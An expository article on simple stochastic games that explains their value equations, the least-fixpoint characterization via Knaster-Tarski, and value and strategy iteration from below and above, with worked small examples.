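# Strategy iteration for simple stochastic games: reaching the least fixpoint from above and from below

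## The game, its value equations and their least solution

A simple stochastic game is a two-player game in which a token moves along the edges of a finite graph. At some nodes a player called Max chooses the next node, at others the opponent, Min, chooses, and at others a fixed probability distribution determines it. The remaining nodes end the game and give Max a payoff between 0 and 1. Max tries to maximize the expected payoff, Min tries to minimize it, and both see the whole graph and every move. The *value* of a node is the expected payoff when the game starts there and both players play optimally. Researchers in the field count chance as half a player, so Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) call these "2½-player" games.

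In computer science, games on graphs are used mainly in automata theory and logic, and in the verification and synthesis of systems (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, *Games on Graphs*). The computational task is nearly always to find the values. In a simple stochastic game, the values satisfy a system of equations, one for each node, but other numbers may satisfy it too. Much of the theory is about distinguishing the values from these other solutions. Strategy iteration, the standard way to get exact values, fixes one player's choices, works out what the opponent can do against them, and then changes the choices that turn out to be poor.

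### Nodes, plays and strategies

The game has four kinds of nodes. Max nodes and Min nodes each have at least one successor, and the player who owns the node chooses which successor the token moves to. An averaging node v has a fixed probability distribution p(v, ·), and the token moves from v to node w with probability p(v, w). A sink v has no successor and has a payoff c(v) between 0 and 1. A play is the sequence of nodes that the token visits. Its payoff is that of the sink it reaches, or 0 if it goes on forever. Most of the difficulty with these games comes from giving infinite plays a payoff of 0.

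Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) uses a simpler version, in which averaging nodes pick each neighbour with equal probability and there are only two sinks, a 0-sink and a 1-sink. Max wins if play reaches the 1-sink, and Min wins otherwise. The two versions are equally expressive as long as the numbers are rational. A sink that pays 1/5 can be replaced by an averaging node that moves to the 1-sink with probability 1/5 and to the 0-sink with probability 4/5, and Bertrand and colleagues show how to build any rational distribution from fair coin flips without making the graph much larger. In Condon's version, the expected payoff is the probability that Max wins.

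A *positional* strategy names one successor for each node the player owns, and the player moves there on every visit. In general, a strategy may also depend on the history of the play or choose successors at random. We write σ for a positional strategy of Max and τ for one of Min. Once both are fixed, only the random moves remain, and the game is a Markov chain. The expected payoff from v is then the sum, over all sinks s, of c(s) times the probability of reaching s from v.

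Both players have optimal positional strategies, a result that goes back to Condon. From every starting node, Max has a single strategy σ that secures at least the value, and Min has a single strategy τ that concedes at most the value, even if the opponent uses memory and randomization. Since a finite graph has finitely many positional strategies, brute force can in principle find the values. This is impractical because fifty Max nodes with two successors each already give 2⁵⁰ strategies, about 10¹⁵.

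The following game is small enough to solve by hand and has most of the difficulties in it. There is a Min node m, a Max node x and an averaging node r. At m, Min chooses between x and a sink that pays 4/5. At x, Max chooses between m and r. From r the token moves to m with probability 1/2 and to a sink that pays 1/5 with probability 1/2. Each player has two positional strategies, so there are four pairs, with these expected payoffs:

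| Max at x moves to | Min at m moves to | Start at m | Start at x | Start at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | x | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |
| m | the 4/5 sink | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| r | x | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| r | the 4/5 sink | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If Max moves to m and Min moves to x, the token alternates between the two nodes forever and Max receives 0. If Max moves to r instead, the token goes round the loop m, x, r. Each lap has an even chance of ending in the 1/5 sink, so the token eventually reaches it with probability 1. From every starting node, Min can hold Max to at most 1/5 by moving to x, and Max can secure at least 1/5 by moving to r, so the value is 1/5 at all three nodes.

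### The value operator

Brute force ignores the structure of the graph. The equations use it, by looking one move ahead. Call any choice of a number between 0 and 1 for every node an *assignment*, and write a(v) for the number that the assignment a gives to v. The *value operator* V turns an assignment a into a new assignment V(a):

- at a Max node v, V(a)(v) is the maximum of a(w) over the successors w of v;
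- at a Min node v, V(a)(v) is the minimum of a(w) over the successors w of v;
- at an averaging node v, V(a)(v) = Σ p(v, w) · a(w), summed over all w;
- at a sink v, V(a)(v) = c(v).

If a already lists the true values, one more move of lookahead changes nothing, so V(a) = a. An assignment with this property is a *fixpoint* of V. For the small game, with the two payoffs written straight into the formulas, the fixpoint equations are

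m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10,

where each letter now stands for the number at its node.

These equations have more than one solution. If m were below 1/5, then r = m/2 + 1/10 would lie strictly between m and 1/5, so x would equal r, and the first equation would give m = r, a contradiction. Hence m is at least 1/5. Then r is at most m, so x = m, and the first equation becomes m = min(m, 4/5), which holds exactly when m is at most 4/5. The fixpoints are therefore m = x = c, r = c/2 + 1/10, for every c from 1/5 to 4/5. The least fixpoint, c = 1/5, gives the true values. Setting c = 4/5 gives the greatest fixpoint, (m, x, r) = (4/5, 4/5, 1/2).

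### The Knaster-Tarski theorem

A least solution exists for reasons that are not specific to this game. We order assignments by writing a ≤ b when a(v) ≤ b(v) at every node. Some pairs are incomparable, but every collection of assignments, finite or infinite, has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, given by the infimum and supremum at each node. An ordered set in which every subset has both bounds is a *complete lattice*. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 do not form a complete lattice, because the set of those below 1/√2 has no rational least upper bound.

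The operator V is *monotone*, meaning that if a ≤ b then V(a) ≤ V(b), because raising the successors' numbers cannot lower a maximum, a minimum or an average. An assignment with V(a) ≤ a is a *pre-fixpoint*, and one with a ≤ V(a) is a *post-fixpoint*. The all-ones assignment is always a pre-fixpoint, and the all-zeros assignment is always a post-fixpoint. In the small game, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is also a pre-fixpoint, since V maps it to (1/2, 1/2, 7/20).

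The Knaster-Tarski theorem states that a monotone function V on a complete lattice has a least fixpoint μV, which is also its least pre-fixpoint, and a greatest fixpoint νV, which is also its greatest post-fixpoint. To prove the first half, let u be the greatest lower bound of all pre-fixpoints. For any pre-fixpoint a, u ≤ a, so by monotonicity V(u) ≤ V(a) ≤ a. Thus V(u) is a lower bound of all pre-fixpoints, and V(u) ≤ u because u is the greatest such bound. Monotonicity then gives V(V(u)) ≤ V(u), so V(u) is itself a pre-fixpoint. Therefore u ≤ V(u), and so V(u) = u. Every fixpoint is a pre-fixpoint, so u is the least fixpoint. The same argument with the order reversed proves the result for the greatest fixpoint.

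Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proves the slightly stronger result that the fixpoints themselves form a complete lattice. In the small game, that lattice is a line segment. Tarski dates the theorem to 1939 and traces it to a version for families of sets that he and Bronisław Knaster proved in 1927.

By the theorem, we can prove that μV lies below an assignment a by applying V once and checking that V(a) ≤ a. The pre-fixpoint (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) thus proves that no node of the small game has a least-fixpoint value above 1/2. There is no equally simple way to prove that a lies *below* μV. If a ≤ V(a), the theorem yields only a ≤ νV, and (3/5, 3/5, 2/5) satisfies that condition although the least fixpoint is 1/5 everywhere. Baldan, Eggert and colleagues (2023), in *Fixpoint Theory*, start from this asymmetry and construct a rule for proving lower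 bounds on μV.

### Why the least fixpoint is the right one

The fixpoint with c = 1/2 assigns 1/2 to both m and x. Each equation holds, but the two numbers depend only on each other, not on the payoff at any sink. Max can keep the 1/2 only by sending the token back to m, from where Min returns it to x. That play never ends, so its payoff is 0.

Baldan and colleagues call such a loop a "vicious cycle" and first illustrate it with a Markov chain, which has no players. A state x stays where it is, moves to a terminal state, or moves into a pair of states y and z, each with probability 1/3. The chain always goes from y to z and from z back to y. The probability of ever terminating is 0 from y and z and 1/2 from x. Yet 1 at every state also solves the equations, because the equations for y and z only require their values to be equal. The second example has two players. Min can move to a sink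 with value 1 or to an averaging node, Max can move to a sink with a tiny value ε or to the same averaging node, and the averaging node leads back to each player with probability 1/2. The true value of all three nodes is ε, but 1 at all three is also a fixpoint, so a wrong solution can be off by 1 − ε, almost the full range of values.

The claim that the values equal μV in every game needs an argument. Bertrand and colleagues give one for games with a single winning node, and it carries over to games with payoffs at the sinks.

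For any fixpoint a and starting node v, Min can keep the expected payoff to at most a(v) by always moving to a successor with the smallest number under a. Under this strategy, the number at the token's position stays the same at Min nodes, stays the same on average at averaging nodes, and stays the same or drops at Max nodes, whatever Max does. Its expectation after k moves is therefore at most a(v). The expected payoff earned by then cannot exceed that expectation, because a equals the payoff at sinks and is non-negative elsewhere. Letting k grow shows that the expected payoff of the whole play is also at most a(v). The argument does not require a to be the least fixpoint, so every fixpoint is an upper bound on what Max can get, though larger fixpoints give weaker bounds.

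Max's half needs a different argument, which uses shortened games where the token has only k moves to reach a sink and the payoff is 0 if it does not. To compute the values of the k-move game, start with 0 everywhere except at the sinks, which carry their payoffs, and apply V k times. By induction on k, the result a_k gives the value at each node. These assignments never decrease as k grows and never exceed μV, so they converge to a limit that is at most μV. Maxima, minima and averages of finitely many numbers are continuous, so this limit is a fixpoint of V and must equal μV, the least one. Given any ε > 0, Max can therefore choose k so large that a_k is within ε of μV at every node, and then play the k-move game optimally. The same play yields at least as high an expected payoff in the full game, so Max can secure at least μV − ε for every ε > 0. Min's half of the argument shows that the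 value cannot exceed μV.

Min's argument does not work for Max with the signs reversed. If Max always moves to a successor with the largest number, the expected number at the token's position never falls, but the token may stay forever on nodes that are not sinks, where the number never turns into a payment. This can happen even when a is the correct assignment μV. In the small game both successors of x have value 1/5, so a greedy Max may choose m, and then earns nothing against Min's best reply. Bertrand and colleagues give an example without chance moves in which Max has a winning move but a greedy strategy never takes it.

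The k-move strategies do not give Max a positional strategy either, because they depend on how many moves are left. To find one, Bertrand and colleagues penalize delay by multiplying the payoff by λ < 1 for every move the play takes. The equations of this discounted game have exactly one solution, and greedy choices are optimal for both players. Since there are only finitely many σ, one of them is optimal for a sequence of λ that tends to 1, and a limit argument shows that this σ is also optimal in the original game. In the small game, the discount breaks the tie at x. If going to m were at least as good as going to r, the value at x would be at most λ² times itself, hence 0, whereas r is worth at least λ/10. So Max goes to r for every λ, and also in the limit.

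### Value iteration

The assignments a_k suggest a very simple algorithm, which applies V repeatedly. This is *value iteration*, or Kleene iteration when it starts at the bottom or top of the lattice. On the small game, iterating from the bottom behaves quite differently from iterating from the top. In the table, the sinks hold their payoffs from the start, and each triple lists the values of m, x and r.

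| Steps | From all zeros | From all ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1/10 | 4/5, 1, 3/5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/10, 1/10 | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/10, 1/10, 3/20 | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/10, 3/20, 3/20 | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 |
| 6 | 3/20, 3/20, 3/20 | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 |

From below, the numbers at m, x and r become equal every three steps. If all three equal some c below 1/5, the next three steps raise first r, then x, then m to c/2 + 1/10, which halves the distance to 1/5. After 3k steps the gap at m is 1/5 divided by 2ᵏ. This pattern follows from the k-move games, where a lap through m, x and r takes three moves and half of the plays still running drop into the sink on each lap. The gap falls below one millionth after 18 laps, or 54 steps, but never reaches zero.

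Halving soon brings the gap below one millionth, which may be accurate enough, but this speed depends on the probabilities at r. Suppose the token moved from r to the 1/5 sink with probability only one in a million and otherwise returned to m. The values would still be 1/5, but the first application of V to the zeros would change r by only 0.0000002 and leave m and x unchanged. A program that halted once the changes fell below one millionth would stop after that step and report roughly 0 at every node. Getting the gap below one millionth would take about twelve million laps. Baldan and colleagues cite Condon's 1990 paper on algorithms for the general fact that convergence can be exponentially slow.

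Iteration from above reaches the greatest fixpoint, νV, after two steps. This gives 4/5 at m, where the correct value is 1/5. Further steps change nothing, so the iteration gives no sign of the error. Running the iteration from both directions until the results meet doesn't help, because at m the lower run approaches 1/5 while the upper run stays at 4/5.

### Origins

The study of stochastic games begins with Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In Shapley's games, both players move simultaneously in each state, and play ends with probability 1. According to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), this was the first general dynamic model of a game, and Shapley proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which the players' behaviour depends only on the current state. His proof included an iterative procedure for approximating the value.

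Strategy iteration grew out of policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960 for Markov decision processes, where only one player has choices. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp extended it to two players in 1966. Their *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* drops Shapley's condition, treats games in which play never ends and the players collect a reward at every step, and gives a convergent algorithm. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) further improved the bounds on the running time of strategy iteration.

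Condon brought the turn-based version to computer science with a 1990 paper on algorithms and a 1992 paper on complexity. The 1992 paper proves that deciding whether Max wins with probability above 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers each have a short proof. Much of the early work assumed *stopping* games, which reach a sink with probability 1 however the players behave and for which V has a single fixpoint. Neither the small game nor the two examples of vicious cycles above are stopping games.

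### One round of strategy iteration

Strategy iteration fixes a strategy from the start, unlike value iteration, which only updates a list of numbers. *A Lattice-Theoretical View of Strategy Iteration* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that works from below as follows. Max starts with any strategy σ. Let V_σ be the operator V with the maximum at each Max node v replaced by a(σ(v)). Its least fixpoint μV_σ gives the expected payoffs when Max plays σ and Min responds optimally, and a linear program can compute it efficiently. At each Max node, Max then switches to a successor with a larger value in μV_σ if there is one, and keeps the current choice on a tie. These steps repeat with the new strategy until no choice changes. The version from above does the same with a strategy τ for Min and the operator V_τ, but switches to successors with smaller values.

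The rounds of strategy iteration produce exact numbers and a corresponding strategy. However, each round requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas a step of value iteration only computes a few maxima and averages.

Knaster-Tarski shows whether each version works from below or above the values. Fixing σ can only lower the results of V, so V_σ(μV) ≤ V(μV) = μV. This makes μV a pre-fixpoint of V_σ, and hence μV_σ ≤ μV. Fixing τ can only raise them, so V(μV_τ) ≤ V_τ(μV_τ) = μV_τ, and hence μV ≤ μV_τ. When Max can no longer improve any choice, μV_σ is a fixpoint of V at or below the least one, so it is the least one. When Min can no longer improve any choice, μV_τ is also a fixpoint of V, but it lies at or above the least one, as (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) does in the small game.

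## Computing the value when one player's strategy is fixed

Every round of strategy iteration requires the exact value of μV_σ or μV_τ. Fixing one player's strategy leaves a Markov decision process, and fixing both leaves a Markov chain. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines these as simple stochastic games with one player and with no players, respectively. The Markov chain is the easiest to evaluate. The only difficulty is a loop with no way out, which also arises when Min still has choices.

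### Both strategies fixed

When σ and τ are fixed, the token moves from each node v to node w with a known probability P(v, w), which is 1 if v belongs to a player and w is the chosen successor. The expected payoffs satisfy a(v) = Σ P(v, w) · a(w) at every node that is not a sink, and a(s) = c(s) at every sink s. These equations are linear. If the token can get trapped in a loop, they have many solutions, and the expected payoffs are the least solution.

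A graph search removes the surplus solutions. Starting from the sinks and following edges backwards, mark every node that has a path to a sink. A token on an unmarked node never reaches a sink, so the payoff there is 0. For the marked nodes other than sinks, let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one to another, and let b(v) = Σ P(v, s) · c(s), summed over the sinks s, be the expected payoff from moving straight into a sink. The payoffs then solve

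(I − Q) a = b,

where I is the identity matrix. This system has exactly one solution. With n marked nodes, the token has a positive chance of leaving them within n moves, wherever it starts, so the entries of Qᵏ tend to 0 as k grows. If (I − Q)y = 0, then y = Qy = Q²y = … = Qᵏy for every k, which forces y = 0. Hence I − Q is invertible, and Gaussian elimination finds a.

An example is the game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10. If Max moves from x to r and Min moves from m to x, every node has a path to the 1/5 sink, and the system m = x, x = r, r = m/2 + 1/10 gives 1/5 everywhere. If Max moves from x to m instead, the first two equations become m = x and x = m, which hold whenever m and x are equal. The search finds no path from m or x to a sink, so it sets both to 0, which leaves r = 1/10.

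Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, do without the search by solving a larger system. In a mean-payoff game each move earns a reward, and the payoff is the average reward per move in the long run. A simple stochastic game becomes one if each sink s gets a loop to itself that earns c(s) on every lap, while all other moves earn 0. Their system has two unknowns per node, g(v) and h(v), and two equations:

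g(v) = Σ P(v, w) · g(w) and g(v) + h(v) = ρ(v) + Σ P(v, w) · h(w),

where ρ(v) is the expected reward for the move out of v. The numbers g(v) are the payoffs, and the system determines them uniquely, though it leaves some freedom in h. On the loop between m and x, the second equation reads g(m) + h(m) = h(x) at m and g(x) + h(x) = h(m) at x. Adding the two gives g(m) + g(x) = 0. Since the first equation makes g(m) and g(x) equal, both are 0.

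### Min's strategy fixed

Suppose now that Min commits to τ and Max is free to reply. Trying every reply would mean evaluating exponentially many Markov chains. A *linear program* avoids this. It asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. For μV_τ, the program is to minimise Σ a(v), summed over all nodes, subject to 0 ≤ a(v) ≤ 1 and

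- a(v) ≥ a(τ(v)) at each Min node v;
- a(v) ≥ a(w) at each Max node v, for every successor w of v;
- a(v) ≥ Σ p(v, w) · a(w) at each averaging node v;
- a(v) ≥ c(v) at each sink v.

A number is at least the maximum of several others exactly when it is at least each of them, so the four lines together are equivalent to a ≥ V_τ(a). The assignments that satisfy the constraints are therefore the pre-fixpoints of V_τ. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, μV_τ is the least pre-fixpoint, so every other pre-fixpoint is at least as large at every node and larger at some node. Every other pre-fixpoint therefore has a larger sum, and μV_τ is the program's only optimal solution. Any positive weights on the nodes would give the same solution.

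Baldan and colleagues adapt Condon's programs and write equations instead of inequalities at every node that does not belong to Max. This rules out some pre-fixpoints but keeps μV_τ, so the optimum is the same. Both versions need the bound a(v) ≥ 0. If two nodes lead only to each other, the other constraints just require their numbers to be equal, and without the bound, minimizing would push both towards minus infinity. With the bound, the minimum is 0, which is the correct payoff for a play that never ends, so the program needs no preliminary graph search.

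In the small game, if Min moves from m to the 4/5 sink, the constraints are m ≥ 4/5, x ≥ m, x ≥ r and r ≥ m/2 + 1/10, and the least solution is (m, x, r) = (4/5, 4/5, 1/2). If Min moves to x, the first constraint becomes m ≥ x. The constraints then give m ≥ x ≥ r ≥ m/2 + 1/10, so m is at least 1/5, and the least solution is 1/5 at all three nodes.

The same approach fails when neither strategy is fixed. At a Min node v, a ≥ V(a) requires a(v) to be at least the minimum of its successors' numbers, and a system of linear inequalities cannot express this condition. The solution set of such a system contains the midpoint of any two of its points. In the small game, (4/5, 1, 3/5) and (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) are pre-fixpoints of V, but their midpoint (1/2, 3/5, 2/5) is not, because min(3/5, 4/5) exceeds 1/2. Fixing τ removes the minimum, so linear inequalities can describe the pre-fixpoints.

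The program returns the node values, which are all Min needs to switch. Finding a best reply for Max takes more care, because a greedy choice may lead into an endless loop. Searching backwards from the sinks with positive payoffs avoids this. The search adds a Min node once its chosen successor has been added, an averaging node once any successor has, and a Max node once a successor of equal value has. Max then moves to that successor. The search reaches every node with a positive value. If it missed some, reducing the values of all the missed nodes by the same small percentage would give a pre-fixpoint below μV_τ, which is impossible. In the small game with τ(m) = x, the search goes from the 1/5 sink to r and then to x, so Max moves from x to r.

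### Max's strategy fixed

With σ fixed, only Min has choices, and V_σ contains minima but no maxima. The inequalities must now point the other way, since a number is *at most* a minimum exactly when it is at most each of the numbers involved. The mirror image of the previous program is to maximise Σ a(v) subject to a ≤ V_σ(a), that is, 0 ≤ a(v) ≤ 1 and

- a(v) ≤ a(w) at each Min node v, for every successor w of v;
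- a(v) ≤ a(σ(v)) at each Max node v;
- a(v) ≤ Σ p(v, w) · a(w) at each averaging node v;
- a(v) ≤ c(v) at each sink v.

The feasible assignments are the post-fixpoints of V_σ, and by the Knaster-Tarski theorem the largest of them is the *greatest* fixpoint, νV_σ. The payoffs are the least fixpoint, μV_σ, so this program computes the wrong values whenever the two fixpoints differ.

The linear program's solution differs from the true values in the small game when Max moves from x to m. The constraints are m ≤ x, m ≤ 4/5, x ≤ m and r ≤ m/2 + 1/10, and the maximum is at x = m = 4/5 and r = 1/2. But Min's best reply is to move from m to x, which keeps the token on the loop forever and gives payoffs of 0 at x and m and 1/10 at r. The error would also end strategy iteration too early, because Max would compare 4/5 at m with 1/2 at r and keep the move to m. With the correct values, Max switches to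 r.

To correct the program, first find the nodes from which Min can avoid every sink with a positive payoff forever, and set them to 0. Start with the set of all nodes except the positive sinks. Then keep deleting nodes by these rules until none applies:

- delete a Max node v if σ(v) is no longer in the set;
- delete an averaging node if any successor it reaches with positive probability is no longer in the set;
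- delete a Min node if none of its successors is still in the set.

The remaining nodes form a set Z. From any node in Z, Min can keep the token in Z, so the payoff is 0. From a deleted node, the token has a positive chance of reaching a positive sink whatever Min does, so Z contains exactly the nodes where μV_σ is 0. The search uses only the edges of the graph, not the sizes of the probabilities. If the program counts how many successors of each Min node remain, it has to check each edge only once.

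| Max at x moves to | Z | Program alone | Search, then program |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | m and x | 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/10 |
| r | empty | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 |

In both rows, r is deleted first because it can move to the 1/5 sink. If Max moves to m, no further rule applies. If Max moves to r, deleting r removes x, and then m has no successor left in the set.

It remains to show that setting Z to 0 is enough, meaning that no loop outside Z can sustain values that are too high. Let b = μV_σ, and let a be any assignment that satisfies the constraints and is 0 on Z. Suppose a is larger than b at some node. Let d be the largest difference a(v) − b(v), and let W be the set of nodes where it occurs. W contains no sink, since a(v) ≤ c(v) = b(v) at every sink v, and no node of Z, since a is 0 on Z. Now take any v in W.

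If v is a Max node, then a(v) ≤ a(σ(v)) and b(v) = b(σ(v)), so the difference at σ(v) is also d, and σ(v) is in W. If v is an averaging node, the difference at v is at most the average of the differences at its successors. None of those exceeds d, so all the successors are in W. If v is a Min node, it has a successor w with b(w) = b(v). Since a(v) ≤ a(w), w is in W too. So no node of W can be the first one the search deletes, and W lies inside Z, a contradiction. Therefore every feasible a is at most b, and since b is feasible, it is the only optimal solution.

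Baldan and colleagues derive the same conclusion from their general test for least fixpoints. They search for a slightly smaller set, the nodes from which Min can make play go on forever. This set excludes sinks with payoff 0 and some nodes that lead to them, but the linear program already assigns those nodes 0.

### What an evaluation costs

The graph searches take little time, and elimination solves a system of n linear equations in roughly n³ arithmetic operations. The linear programs, which have one unknown per node and about one constraint per edge, take most of the time. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first algorithm to solve linear programs in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method followed in 1984. Each round of strategy iteration therefore takes polynomial time.

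For decades, however, this guarantee depended on how many digits the input numbers had. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers both slow down each operation of the ellipsoid method and increase the number of operations. Interior-point methods have a related problem, since they approach the optimum by reducing an error and typically need a final rounding step to make the answer exact.

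Solving linear equations has no such dependence. In the small game, r could instead lead to the 1/5 sink with probability p and back to m otherwise. If Max then moves to r and Min moves to x, the equations reduce to p · m = p/5. Dividing by p gives m = 1/5 in one operation, whether p is 1/2 or a fraction with a thousand digits.

An algorithm with this kind of independence is *strongly polynomial*. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by two conditions. The number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be at most polynomial in *how many* numbers the input contains, regardless of their length. The numbers computed along the way must also have length polynomial in the length of the input. Without the second condition, an algorithm could start with 2 and square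 it repeatedly, reaching a number with about 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits after only a hundred multiplications. Even Gaussian elimination needs some care to keep its fractions short.

Stephen Smale put strongly polynomial linear programming on a 1998 list of problems for the next century, and it was still open when Dadush and colleagues wrote in October 2026. Researchers had solved special cases, including discounted Markov decision processes, but the programs for μV_τ and μV_σ have no discount. Earlier work had also constructed families of linear programs on which interior-point methods that follow a central path to the optimum take exponentially many steps.

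OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 with the preprint *Strongly polynomial linear programming*. Kalai (2026) describes this result, among others, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of arithmetic operations in one round of strategy iteration is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the number of nodes and edges alone. Probabilities and payoffs with many digits still make each operation slower, but they no longer add operations. The number of positional strategies doesn't depend on the probabilities or payoffs either, so bounding the number of rounds by the number of strategies gives a bound on the operations in the whole run that is also independent of them.

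The advance is theoretical so far. Lu and colleagues adapt a search procedure from the preprint to find approximate fixpoints. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows like d⁶⁰, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of unknowns. For ten unknowns, d⁶⁰ is 10⁶⁰.

Policy iteration is the usual alternative to linear programming. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (Friedmann, 2011) treats it as the same technique as strategy iteration. To find Max's best reply to τ, policy iteration starts with any σ, evaluates the Markov chain, switches Max's choices wherever another successor has a larger value, and repeats until no switch is left. Each step only requires solving a system of linear equations, but the method lacks the polynomial guarantee of linear programming. The final values are a fixpoint of V_τ, and they are the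 least one because no strategy of Max can achieve more than μV_τ.

Policy iteration for Min's best reply to σ can return values that are too high, as the uncorrected linear program does. Suppose that Max moves from x to m in the small game and Min starts by moving from m to the 4/5 sink. Both m and x then have value 4/5. Since x and the sink tie, Min keeps the old choice and the iteration stops, although moving to x would reduce the payoff to 0. Running the search for Z first and fixing its nodes at 0 prevents this too. From every other node, the token then reaches either Z or a sink with probability 1 whatever Min does, so only one fixpoint remains.

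## Iterating from above by switching Min's choices

Once we can compute μV_τ exactly, by linear programming or otherwise, improving τ only takes a comparison of numbers at each Min node. The procedure from above is:

1. Choose any strategy τ for Min.
2. Compute a = μV_τ, the expected payoffs when Min plays τ and Max replies as well as possible.
3. At every Min node v that has a successor w with a(w) < a(τ(v)), switch τ(v) to a successor with the smallest number. Keep all other choices.
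4. If step 3 changed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and report a.

The small game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10 has a single Min node, so a run on it is too short to show much. A slightly larger game has two Min nodes, m and n, a Max node x and an averaging node r:

m = min(n, 1/2), n = min(x, 3/5), x = max(r, 3/10), r = m/2 + 1/10.

The fractions inside the minima and the maximum are payoffs of sinks. From r, the token moves with equal probability to m or to a sink with payoff 1/5. Suppose Min starts by moving to a sink from both m and n.

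| Round | Min at m moves to | Min at n moves to | m | n | x | r | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 1/2 sink | the 3/5 sink | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/20 | 7/20 | n, to x |
| 2 | the 1/2 sink | x | 1/2 | 7/20 | 7/20 | 7/20 | m, to n |
| 3 | n | x | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/4 | none |

In round 1, r is worth 7/20. Max prefers it to the 3/10 sink, so x is worth 7/20 too. That is less than 3/5, so Min switches at n. At m, Min keeps the 1/2 sink because n is still worth 3/5 in this round. Min switches from the sink to n in round 2, when the value of n has dropped to 7/20. After both switches, going round the loop would earn Max only 1/5, so Max takes the 3/10 sink in the new evaluation. Every lap of the loop passes through r, where play leaves the loop and ends with probability 1/2. This is therefore a stopping game, so V has only one fixpoint and the last row gives the true values.

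### Why the values never rise

Every μV_τ is an upper bound on μV, since fixing Min's choices cannot lower the results of V. The two are equal if Min always moves to a successor with the smallest value under μV. Choosing this strategy directly requires knowing μV, so the procedure has to approach it through the values of worse strategies.

To see that each round moves in the right direction, let a = μV_τ, and let τ' be the strategy after the switches.

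- V_τ'(a) = V(a). The two operators can differ only at Min nodes. At a switched node, τ' chooses a successor with the smallest number. At any other Min node, no successor has a smaller number than τ(v), so a(τ(v)) is already the minimum.
- V(a) ≤ V_τ(a), because a minimum is at most each of the numbers it ranges over.
- V_τ(a) = a, because a is a fixpoint of V_τ.

Together, these give V_τ'(a) ≤ a, so a is a pre-fixpoint of V_τ'. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, μV_τ' ≤ a. Switching to τ' therefore doesn't raise any node's value, whatever Max's new best reply is.

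At a switched node the value strictly falls. Write b for μV_τ', and let v be such a node. Since b ≤ a and V_τ' is monotone,

b(v) = V_τ'(b)(v) ≤ V_τ'(a)(v) = a(τ'(v)) < a(τ(v)) = a(v).

So the new value at v is at most the old value of its new successor. In the game above, Min switches m from the 1/2 sink to n when n is worth 7/20, so m's value must fall to 7/20 or lower. It falls to 3/10, because lowering m's value also lowers the value of r, and then the values of x and n. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, prove the corresponding bound for games in which both players move at the same time.

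The proof also works if, in step 3, Min switches at only some of the nodes where a switch would help, or chooses a successor whose value is lower than the current one's but not the lowest. V_τ'(a) then lies between V(a) and a, so a is still a pre-fixpoint of V_τ', and the value still falls at every switched node.

Changing a choice on a tie does not disrupt the descent either. If a assigns another successor of v the same value as τ(v), switching to that successor leaves V_τ'(a)(v) equal to a(v), so a is again a pre-fixpoint of V_τ' and no value can rise. Baldan and colleagues note that their algorithm from above works with or without such changes, as long as each round also contains a strict improvement.

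But a round that changes only tied choices may make no progress. Suppose the small game had two sinks with value 4/5, both available from m. Min could then switch between them every round, and a program that stops only when τ stops changing would run forever, computing the same three values each time. Keeping the old choice on a tie prevents this.

### When no choice can be switched

If no Min node has a successor with a lower value than its current choice, each choice already attains the minimum, so V(a) = V_τ(a) = a. Conversely, if Min can switch at v, then V(a)(v) < a(v). The procedure therefore halts exactly when a is a fixpoint of V. This fixpoint is μV in a stopping game but may lie above μV in other games.

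In the small game, the iteration can halt far above the true values. If Min starts by moving from m to the 4/5 sink, Max's best move from x is to m, and the evaluation gives (m, x, r) = (4/5, 4/5, 1/2). The only comparison is at m, where the sink and x both have the number 4/5, so Min keeps the old choice and the run halts after one round. The true value is 1/5 at all three nodes. If Min instead starts by moving from m to x, the run also halts after one round, but with the correct values.

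The tie is misleading because the value 4/5 at x already assumes that Min moves to the sink when Max returns the token to m. Comparing the two successors therefore tests only what happens if Min moves to x once and then follows τ. Max returns the token to m, Min moves to the sink, and Max still gets 4/5. Any finite number of detours through x before the sink would give the same result.

The payoff changes only if Min moves to x *every* time. Max then earns nothing by returning to m and has to move to r, which is worth 1/5. The tie hides this because, once Min stops moving to the sink, the numbers at m and x form a vicious cycle in which each depends only on the other.

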